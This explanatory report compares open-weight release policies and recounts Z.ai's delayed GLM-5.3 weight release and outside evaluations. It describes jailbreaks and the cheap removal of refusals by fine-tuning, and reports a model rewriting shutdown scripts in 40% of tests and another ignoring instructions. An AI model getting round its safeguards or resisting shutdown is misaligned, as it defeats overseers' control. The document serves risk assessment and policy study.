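| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Best hosted model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier | Compared with the fixed limit of 70 |
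|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 62 | 55 | L2 | Below |
| May | 61 | 72 | 60 | L1 | Below |
| September | 68 | 80 | 74 | L2 | Above |
| The next January | 78 | 88 | 77 | L1 | Above |

In January, DeepSeek's new model scores 55, higher than any downloadable model, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. By May, another company has published a model that scores 61. DeepSeek's next model scores 60, but it is classified as L1 because it no longer beats the best downloadable model.

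In September, a DeepSeek model scores 74. The red-line analysis puts it only one point below the red line, and the committee refuses to publish the weights. A competitor with no such policy then releases an open-weight model that scores 78. The following January, DeepSeek has a model that scores 77, which is past the red line. But it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it is classified as L1, which doesn't require a red-line analysis.

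DeepSeek could still stop that release, because its promise not to publish a model with unacceptable remaining risk also applies below the upper tiers. But it would have to find the problem through its usual assessment, without the analysis designed to detect it. Real cases would also be less clear-cut than the table, because a red line concerns the harm a model could lead to, which no single test score measures.

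Under a fixed limit, models with the same score get the same release decision, whenever they are tested. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit, often for abilities no model has yet shown. A badly chosen limit stays in place until somebody changes it, and a company under pressure may be tempted to raise it.

The classification also depends on the gap between the two reference groups. If an open-weight model matched the best hosted models in some area, L2 would disappear there. Every model below their shared level would be L1, and every other model would be L3.

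### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues take their red lines from the same July framework, as well as its "yellow lines", which are early signs that a model is approaching a red line. They apply their advice only to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas are close to the best available, to avoid burdening the thousands of smaller releases. The document consists of recommendations and doesn't commit Z.ai to particular limits for its next model.

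They judge a model on four dimensions.

The deployment environment consists of the industry where people use the model, the local rules, the users and any oversight. A hosted model has one main operator, who can enforce the same conditions everywhere, but a developer that releases weights won't know whether a downloaded copy is running in a hospital, a bank or a private home.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of human actor. Ordinary users run models unmodified and copy published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build tools around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. A developer can deny some of these people access to a hosted service, but once it publishes the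 weights, all of them can use the model.

Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, the relevant measure is the most a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, which may be much more than the developer's own finished version can do.

Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. It depends on things like how quickly organisations patch their software, whether people can recognise manipulation, and whether companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

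The environment, the threat sources and the model's capability together determine how much danger a release creates. The model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society's resilience allows it to absorb. There is no formula, so developers have to judge the four factors together. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to release in March and acceptable in September. For example, a model that is good at exploiting a common server program does much less damage once most operators have installed the fix.

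#### Why the threshold is lower for weights

The same score on a biology test indicates more danger when a model is released as a public download than when it is offered through an API, because the download comes without guardrails and more kinds of people can reach the model and change it. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a level of ability that would still be acceptable in a hosted model.

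They also note that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open weights, because they depend on whether the built-in safeguards last. They want developers to report that uncertainty along with the estimate. They leave it to judgement how much lower the threshold should be. DeepSeek's safety margin at L3 works in a similar way, since requiring a developer to stay some distance below a red line in effect lowers the line. DeepSeek requires that margin for weights but not for its hosted service.

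Tse and colleagues think developers may be able to raise the threshold again if outside researchers find and fix enough weaknesses in open models.

#### Green, yellow and red

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people strip the safeguards or fine-tune the model to do harm | Publishes the weights, with documentation, and follows reports of problems |
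| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Restricts access or opens it in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | Beyond a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The condition for green is demanding because it covers altered copies of a model as well as the original. A model that contains the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent can't qualify just by refusing to share it. DeepSeek's lowest tier instead requires that a stronger model already be public.

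For a hosted model, the yellow zone means selling access with identity checks, filters and closer monitoring. Developers can't enforce these controls once the weights have been downloaded, so for an open-weight model, the yellow zone mostly means delaying the public release of the weights. Tse and colleagues give the staged release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example.

If a developer discovers only after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting platforms, cloud companies and defenders to respond. The developer may also be slow to find out, because methods for monitoring released models are underdeveloped. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* as an example of a developer admitting this.

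This framework also compares a model with others, mainly to decide how much work is needed before release. A model that exceeds the best hosted models needs the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simpler checks. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, later training stages, the tools the model can use or the release method. An assessment done for an API launch would therefore not be enough for publishing the weights a month later.

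### Whether loss of control belongs on the list

DeepSeek tests for loss of control before it publishes weights. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of those they examine because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting the model does. They will add it if such evidence appears. However, their red zone still refers to the loss-of-control red lines in the July framework, so a model that crossed one of those lines would fail.

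Part of the disagreement arises because the two documents differ in scope. Tse and colleagues set out to identify what openness adds. DeepSeek's policy also covers its hosted service, where a model's danger matters regardless of one's view on releasing weights.

There is a case for the omission, because a model that resists being shut down is a problem wherever it runs. It is perhaps most dangerous inside the company that built it, where it may have access to large computers and to the training of its successor. But releasing the weights makes some of the behaviour on DeepSeek's list easier. A model can copy itself elsewhere without stealing its own weights if it can download them. People can also fine-tune a released model to act more independently, and nobody can stop every copy. These arguments rest on how the systems work, and no incident has yet settled the matter. Concordia AI does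 test open-weight models for such behaviour, and had just tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the company's request.

### Testing the worst case

DeepSeek's test without guardrails measures a model as it is released. OpenAI tried a more ambitious test with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before release, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning.

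For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. It then tested the altered models for severe risks, alongside hosted models and other open-weight models.

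Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The test used both kinds of limit. The comparison with o3 measured the model against a fixed threshold, since anything weaker than o3 was also below High. The comparison with open models estimated marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. On DeepSeek's later scale, a small lead in biology would have put gpt-oss at L2, and the committee would have had to review it.

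OpenAI simulated an attacker with expert staff, so its test is a better guide to the danger from well-resourced groups than any test of the unmodified model. But the test covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought of in 2025, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also designed the attack and interpreted the results.

Tse and colleagues want developers to be required to run tests of this kind before releasing the weights of any frontier model. The tests would cover fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models and direct edits to the weights, since a downloader can do any of these. Auditors would need full access to the weights to check the work.

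### Is the model safe, and is the ecosystem ready?

Thinking Machines Lab divides the decision into two questions. The first is whether the model is safe, which covers what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it for them, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second is whether the ecosystem is ready. The ecosystem here means the organisations and people who will have to deal with the model once it is public.

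Thinking Machines Lab describes readiness as layers of defence. Individual organisations have to be able to patch their systems early or catch an attack while it is happening, and researchers have to develop tools that let AI models strengthen defences on a large scale. This is close to what Tse and colleagues call societal resilience, but the lab puts more emphasis on what a developer can do to increase it.

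The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It therefore proposes opening access in stages. A developer might start with a monitored API, let people fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and give vetted defenders more access than others. At each step it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The stages have to be quick, because what defenders learn from a model goes out of date as better ones appear.

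New evidence could lead the company to withhold a model's weights, and better defences could make a model it withholds this year safe enough to release next year. Improved defences are a better reason for relaxing a limit than a competitor's release, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason the company acted on.

It is uncertain how much open weights help defenders. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it, and look for flaws without showing their code to a supplier. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, and cite Nvidia's July 2026 announcement of an industry alliance for open and secure AI. Thinking Machines Lab accepts the benefit but points out that attackers could use the same model to speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems. Which effect is larger probably depends on how fast people install fixes, which varies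 a lot between organisations such as banks and village schools.

#### How it judged Inkling

The company applied its approach to Inkling and Inkling-Small, the two open-weight models it had just released. Neither was among the most capable models at the time, so the main question was whether publishing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines Lab needed more than a low score on dangerous abilities to decide whether its models' weights could be released. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, suitability for fine-tuning or general ease of use could make an existing danger easier to exploit.

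The testing had three parts. In its own evaluations, the company tested what the models knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks involving tool use, and harmful prompts paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The models did about as well as other open-weight models on all of these evaluations. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, covering general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and behaviour related to loss of control. Finally, the company fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

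This programme is thorough for a model that nobody thought was at the frontier, but its conclusion rests on a comparison with existing open-weight models. If those models were already too dangerous, finding that Inkling was no worse would be less reassuring than it sounds.

### What a release adds, and how it adds up

The argument for judging models by marginal risk is that if a new model gives people nothing they couldn't already get easily elsewhere, publishing it does little harm, while withholding it deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of something useful. A model's ability to explain a dangerous technique is weak evidence that releasing it adds risk if a textbook or last year's model explains the technique equally well. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but add that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available, so claims of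 low marginal risk are often poorly supported.

The main reply is that small increases accumulate. Suppose twelve developers each release a model over two years, and each release raises the chance of a serious attack by 3% of its previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed very little. But after the twelfth release, the chance is about 43% higher than at the start (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43), and no single decision was responsible. These numbers are also invented, and real increases would be much harder to measure.

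The 3% in the example also depends on when each developer takes its baseline. A company that compares its model with the best one available last week will always find a small difference, but it might find a large one if it used models from two years earlier. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. DeepSeek's five-part risk estimate includes cumulative risk, so it goes beyond assessing each release alone. Nobody has yet specified a total beyond which another small increase would be unacceptable.

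Test scores can also make the marginal risk look smaller than it is. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs several servers to run at full precision. A model that scored slightly lower on a hacking test but ran on a laptop would be L1 by DeepSeek's comparison, yet it would make that ability available to far more people. The same is true of a model that is cheaper, faster or better in a language that earlier models handled badly. DeepSeek could account for this in its written estimate, but the tier, which determines how much scrutiny a model gets, depends on the comparison of abilities.

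The decision also depends on which baseline a developer compares its weights against. Releasing weights can add risk even when a hosted model can already do the same things, because the hosted model has guardrails and its developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. DeepSeek's tiers partly reflect this, because a model that catches up with the hosted frontier gets the strictest treatment rather than an exemption.

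The hardest case is the last row of the hypothetical table, where a model past the red line is already public and can't be recalled. A developer with a slightly weaker model can reasonably say that withholding it would protect almost nobody. That developer would be right, and every later developer could correctly say the same about its own release. A similar argument weakened the pledges to pause.

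DeepSeek now requires a red-line analysis only for models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model. It could address part of the problem by also requiring one for L1 models whenever the reference model is near or past a red line. DeepSeek might still publish the model, but it would have to record that the model was dangerous in its own right and that the company was relying on someone else's release to justify its own.

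## Holding back the weights: the GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, about three months before it and Concordia AI published their framework. Its new model, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking than the company had expected. Z.ai began selling access to the model but withheld the weights for two weeks. Outside tests of the released weights now make it possible to judge some of what the delay achieved.

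### What Z.ai announced on 14 August

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. All of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer teaches a finished base model to carry out tasks. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported, however, that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company evidently wanted the model to get better at finding bugs, but was surprised by how much it improved.

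The model card compares the two versions on three cybersecurity tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best hosted model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (locating known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | Claude Fable 5, 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a working exploit) | 24.4 | 54.4 | Claude Fable 5, 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 293 |

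GLM-5.2 was already fairly close to the best hosted models at finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher, slightly above those models. Its gains in exploiting flaws were far larger. These gains are more worrying because defenders can often fix a flaw once it is found, while attackers still have to turn it into a working exploit. GLM-5.3 also scored well above the earlier Kimi K3, which got 32.2 on ExploitBench.

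Z.ai ran these tests itself. It removed version histories and blocked most websites so that the model could not look up the answers. On CyberGym, it gave the model one try at each of 1,507 tasks, with no time limit. A high CyberGym score doesn't mean a model will find many new flaws. The software firm noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a result from the original CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

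Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The affected software included the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. SC Media reports that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. The difference matters for deciding how long to hold back the weights, since a medium flaw is usually less urgent.

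### The two weeks before the weights came out

SiliconANGLE reported that customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding subscription from the first day. Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, under a "trusted access" programme described in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai opened the API on 19 August and promised to release the weights on Friday of the following week, according to 凤凰网's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026). Z.ai published them as promised on 28 August.

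The best-documented early users are the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai before its launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories, among them Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. All of them are Chinese, but they found flaws in products used worldwide, including Windows, macOS and Android. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and invited open-source maintainers to have their projects scanned.

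Much less is known about what Z.ai did to the model itself. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions added safeguards against malicious requests. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai's Li Zixuan said when the weights came out that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive security evaluation because of the model's abilities. The model card details how Z.ai ran its benchmarks but contains no results from those two weeks and no list of changes. Cornelißen, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay accomplished, though he thought it notable that a company used to releasing quickly had postponed anything at all.

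Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as the reason for such a delay, eWeek reports. The length of Z.ai's delay was less unusual, since Moonshot had planned one only three days shorter for Kimi K3 a month earlier. Moonshot opened hosted access to the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI.

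Z.ai also lost little business by holding back the weights, since it was selling the model throughout and for two weeks was the only company that could sell it.

### The licence

GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, but Cornelißen describes one clause that differs. It applies to any company that sells access to models as a service and has, with its affiliates, taken in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

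The review clause applies to the largest cloud companies and almost nobody else. Starting with them makes some sense, because a badly protected service there could reach many people. But these companies already have staff who look for abuse and can ban customers. A small hosting company where nobody monitors for abuse needs no review, and neither does anyone who runs a private copy. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since it gives Z.ai some say over the companies best placed to undercut its own API.

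It doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. Z.ai published that model's weights on 27 August, a day before the main release, under the ordinary MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that people had already been using Flash on other companies' platforms under a false name, Ox Alpha.

### What the two American assessments found

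*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures from CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but placed it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, against 44.4%.

Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier and given it only to trusted partners because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, with 100 tasks based on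 open-source projects, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on that test.

Put side by side, the ExploitBench results look inconsistent:

| Tester | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Fable 5, 78.0% | Partial credit, combining three rounds |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best American model, 100% | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
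| Anthropic | 50 of 410 (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (14%) | Complete exploits only, every attempt counted |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each report counted as a success. Z.ai and CAISI used similar rules and got similar scores, which suggests that Z.ai was honest about this ability in the model card. Anthropic counted only finished exploits, so its percentages are much lower for both models. The two American reports gave nearly the same estimate of how far behind GLM-5.3 was, although Anthropic's sounds more alarming. Anthropic found it about level with a model from the spring, and CAISI found it about four months behind the best.

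#### How well the safeguards held

GLM-5.3 usually refuses when asked outright to attack an important system. Anthropic tried three simple ways to get past these refusals, running each 50 times in a simulated setting. The model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of runs. With only 50 runs, the true rate for the 64% method could be anywhere from about half to three-quarters, but even half would be poor for a safeguard.

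Fasano and colleagues add that the same attempts failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, however, an ordinary customer can try only one of the three approaches on Claude, the one that worked 64% of the time. The other two need a level of control that anyone with downloaded weights has but that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. So only the first of these comparisons shows that Claude's safeguards are stronger, while the other two show the advantage of not releasing the weights.

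Anthropic also permanently removed most of the refusals from its own copy. The model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and refused between 2% and 12% afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. The work cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the release.

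In two further sessions, Anthropic's researchers used the models much as a skilled attacker might. In one, GLM-5.3 worked on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices.

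Anthropic competes directly with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Anthropic's hosted models. Vonk points out that Anthropic never mentions the two-week delay in its report and ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. This is a reason to be wary of the phrase "without meaningful safeguards", but a weaker reason to doubt the measurements, since the weights are public and anyone with the hardware, including Z.ai, can repeat the tests. CAISI's separate results on the model's abilities are also broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

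In its August post on X, Z.ai had already conceded the main point, that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were out. It argued in its defence that an open world "must also have an open shield" and that attackers would not be the only ones to benefit.

Two later tests are further evidence of a large jump in ability. Irregular, a security research company, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

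### Use by defenders and attackers

The clearest example of defensive use involves the previous version, GLM-5.2. Axios reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on leading American models stopped those models from helping. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer who had the same problem in August, when a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code. A downloaded model is useful in such cases because nobody else's filter can block the work. Z.ai and its partners also found flaws, which is a benefit if somebody fixes them.

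By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert for this, and he thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that the worst predictions were wrong, or at least premature. But the period is less than six weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

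The hardware requirements may have slowed some attackers. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 1,500 gigabytes uncompressed. Compressed copies appeared on the day of the release, the smallest of them 217 gigabytes, with a noticeable loss of quality. Cornelißen argues that anyone who can afford suitable machines could already have paid for an API, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied. He underrates the value of a model whose supplier can't ban its users, as he partly accepts.

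### What two weeks could achieve

The delay gave maintainers time to fix flaws that Z.ai had reported, and let Z.ai's partners search for more before everyone else had the model. How much this helped depends on how many of the 1,097 more serious flaws had fixes by 28 August, and on how many users had installed them. Large companies can sometimes patch their systems in days, but two weeks is very little time for a volunteer project that receives dozens of reports at once, or for a hospital that updates its systems every few months.

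The two-week delay was also short compared with the lead defenders already had. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since the spring and had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind Mythos Preview, two more weeks lengthened the lead by about an eighth. The extra time was probably more useful to organisations that Anthropic hadn't chosen as partners, such as smaller open-source projects. But they needed access to GLM-5.3 during those two weeks, and only organisations that Z.ai approved could get its full cyber functions.

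Hardening the model was a less realistic aim, since neither new filters on Z.ai's servers nor better refusal training could do much to stop someone willing to spend $1,200 on altering the weights. Z.ai had good reason to know this, because NIST (2026) had warned in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even though it found GLM-5.2 possibly harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

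Z.ai could also have learned this during the delay. Anthropic spent less on removing the refusals than many companies spend on laptops for two new employees, and a developer could finish such a test well within two weeks. If Z.ai did run one, defenders would have known what to expect had it published the result.

A more sceptical article in Lawfare argued in July that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. On this view, a delay of any length addresses the wrong problem. The case for securing systems is hard to dispute, but doing so takes time, and a delay before release is one of the few ways a developer can provide some.

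### What would have justified waiting longer

Delaying longer to harden the model would have made sense only if Z.ai had a method that might work, and nobody has shown that training-data filters or tamper-resistant training can remove hacking ability from a model of this size. The need for patches is a stronger argument for waiting. If most of the serious flaws were still open in late August, publishing a tool that could find them again would have been hard to defend. Z.ai could have tied the release to fixing a stated share of the flaws, with a latest date so that one slow maintainer couldn't hold it up. Fixing the known flaws still wouldn't have been enough on its own, since Anthropic found new browser flaws in a single day.

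Evidence about complete attacks would have mattered too. Z.ai's benchmarks mostly test single steps, while Irregular's scenarios test whether a model can string many steps together. If Z.ai's partners had run tests like these in August, with the refusals removed and active defenders on the network, frequent success would have supported a delay of months. Success that was rare and took a lot of computing would have supported going ahead.

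A decision never to publish the weights needs a stronger justification than this. It would be reasonable if the altered model could cheaply cause severe damage that patching could not prevent soon enough, and if people could not already do the same with other downloadable models. Z.ai's own figures suggested that the second condition might hold, because GLM-5.3 was far ahead of Kimi K3 at building exploits. Under DeepSeek's later tiers, GLM-5.3 would have required a red-line analysis. It might even have fallen into the strictest tier, since it beat the best hosted models on CyberGym, though it trailed them badly on the exploit tests.

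One reason not to withhold the weights permanently is that software flaws can be fixed, so the danger from a given level of hacking ability should fall over time, while the danger from knowledge of biological weapons may not. Other developers were also catching up. Ten weeks after GLM-5.3, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with stronger general ability. The public evidence therefore supports a delay of some months better than it supports keeping the weights private for good, but it is thin, and much of it appeared only after the release.

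Z.ai named the release date at least nine days in advance, while its safety evaluation was still under way. It may have been ready to postpone again if the results were bad. But it didn't publish what results would have made it postpone, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation could have changed the decision.

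## What outside evaluators can check, and on whose terms

Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, outsiders could measure how well the model built exploits and how cheaply they could remove its refusals. This is external evaluation, in which people outside the developer test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Outsiders still can't check what Z.ai did in the two weeks before the release. That would take a compliance audit, which examines whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires.

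Evaluators and auditors need different evidence. Suppose DeepSeek publishes the weights of a model from L2, the middle tier of its December policy. An evaluator can give the model hacking tasks and grade the results. An auditor would ask for the records of the red-line analysis and for the ethics committee's minutes, to see whether the committee approved the release before the weights were published. The evaluator might find no serious danger even though the company had skipped half the steps in its policy. A company could also follow every step and still release a dangerous model because its rules were too weak.

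Publishing weights makes evaluation much easier but does nothing for audits, since a weights file contains no committee minutes.

### Compliance audits

An auditor needs a written standard to compare a company's conduct with. In June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no full framework, so an auditor could have held them only to the law. DeepSeek has since written a policy, but according to 程, the company's own ethics committee both carries out and oversees it.

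Anthropic promises an outside audit about once a year, but the Future of Life Institute found that frameworks across the industry sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

Anthropic has committed to an audit, but that should not be counted as having passed one. The Institute's summary names no completed audit at any of the nine companies it graded. This is weak evidence that none had been completed, because the Institute stopped collecting material on 3 June and a summary can leave things out.

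External evaluation is more common, but it varies between companies. The index grades companies on risk assessment, which covers both internal and external testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. OpenAI ranked first in this area partly because it had worked with various outside testers.

| Kind of developer | External evaluation | Compliance audit |
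|---|---|---|
| Mostly hosted models, established framework (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Outsiders test the models, sometimes with special access | Anthropic promises one about once a year; the index recommends one for Google DeepMind |
| Published framework, weaker record (Meta, xAI) | Outsiders have found jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 | The index recommends that Meta set up a way of auditing its framework |
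| Open weights, very recent policy (DeepSeek) | One assessment that DeepSeek commissioned and several that it didn't | An internal committee oversees the policy |
| Open weights, no full framework by June 2026 (Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral) | Several tests of Z.ai's models | No company framework to audit against in June |

### What makes an evaluation worth having

The developer of a hosted model largely decides how deeply outsiders can test it. Evaluators can get at least an ordinary customer's account, and the developer can give them much more access. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American evaluator CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It tested the three American models with the public versions' filters switched off, so that refusals would not make the models look less able than they were.

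The timing of an outside evaluation determines what anyone can do about the result. If the evaluation happens before release, a bad result can still stop the release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before releasing it. Thinking Machines Lab also had outside testers examine Inkling before it published the weights.

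Evaluators can have a stake in their findings whoever pays for the work, though people often ask about payment first. A fee that depends on the findings would be a clear conflict of interest, and even an evaluator on a fixed fee may hope the client will hire it again. Evaluators who fund their own work have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the American export controls aimed at Chinese AI companies. Fasano and colleagues, who tested GLM-5.3, work for one of Z.ai's competitors.

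A developer's right to edit or block an evaluator's report probably matters more than its funding of the evaluation. A developer that can veto publication can allow only flattering reports to appear, and readers can't tell how many others were blocked.

Even a damning evaluation usually doesn't require anyone to act. The Amazon researchers' report on Claude Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal only because the US government issued an order.

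### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of its flagship model. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the findings. DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and had no veto over them.

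Those terms are good, but the access and timing were weaker. Concordia AI could reach the model only through an API. DeepSeek released the model on 13 August, according to the news article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, and Concordia AI published its assessment in late November. By then people had been using the model for about fifteen weeks, and it was too late for the evaluation to stop the release.

Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and the European AI Office picked it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of external evaluators. It also has ties to the companies it evaluates. It co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and another with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was among the models it compared with DeepSeek's. None of this shows bias, and Concordia AI did publish some unflattering results. But a company that advises developers,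 helps write their standards and then grades their models has more reasons to stay on good terms with them than a company that only tests models.

#### What Concordia AI found

The evaluators tested the model in five areas of risk, with and without guardrails. They compared it with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Area | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model can help people find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. |
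| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and could make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. |
| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but trails the best models tested in advanced reasoning and in knowledge of hazardous compounds. |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuading people on harmful topics far more than its predecessor did, but clearly less than other models. |
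| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases. |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models and the best hosted models. Concordia AI worried most about misuse in cyberattacks and biology. It found the August model much safer than the April version.

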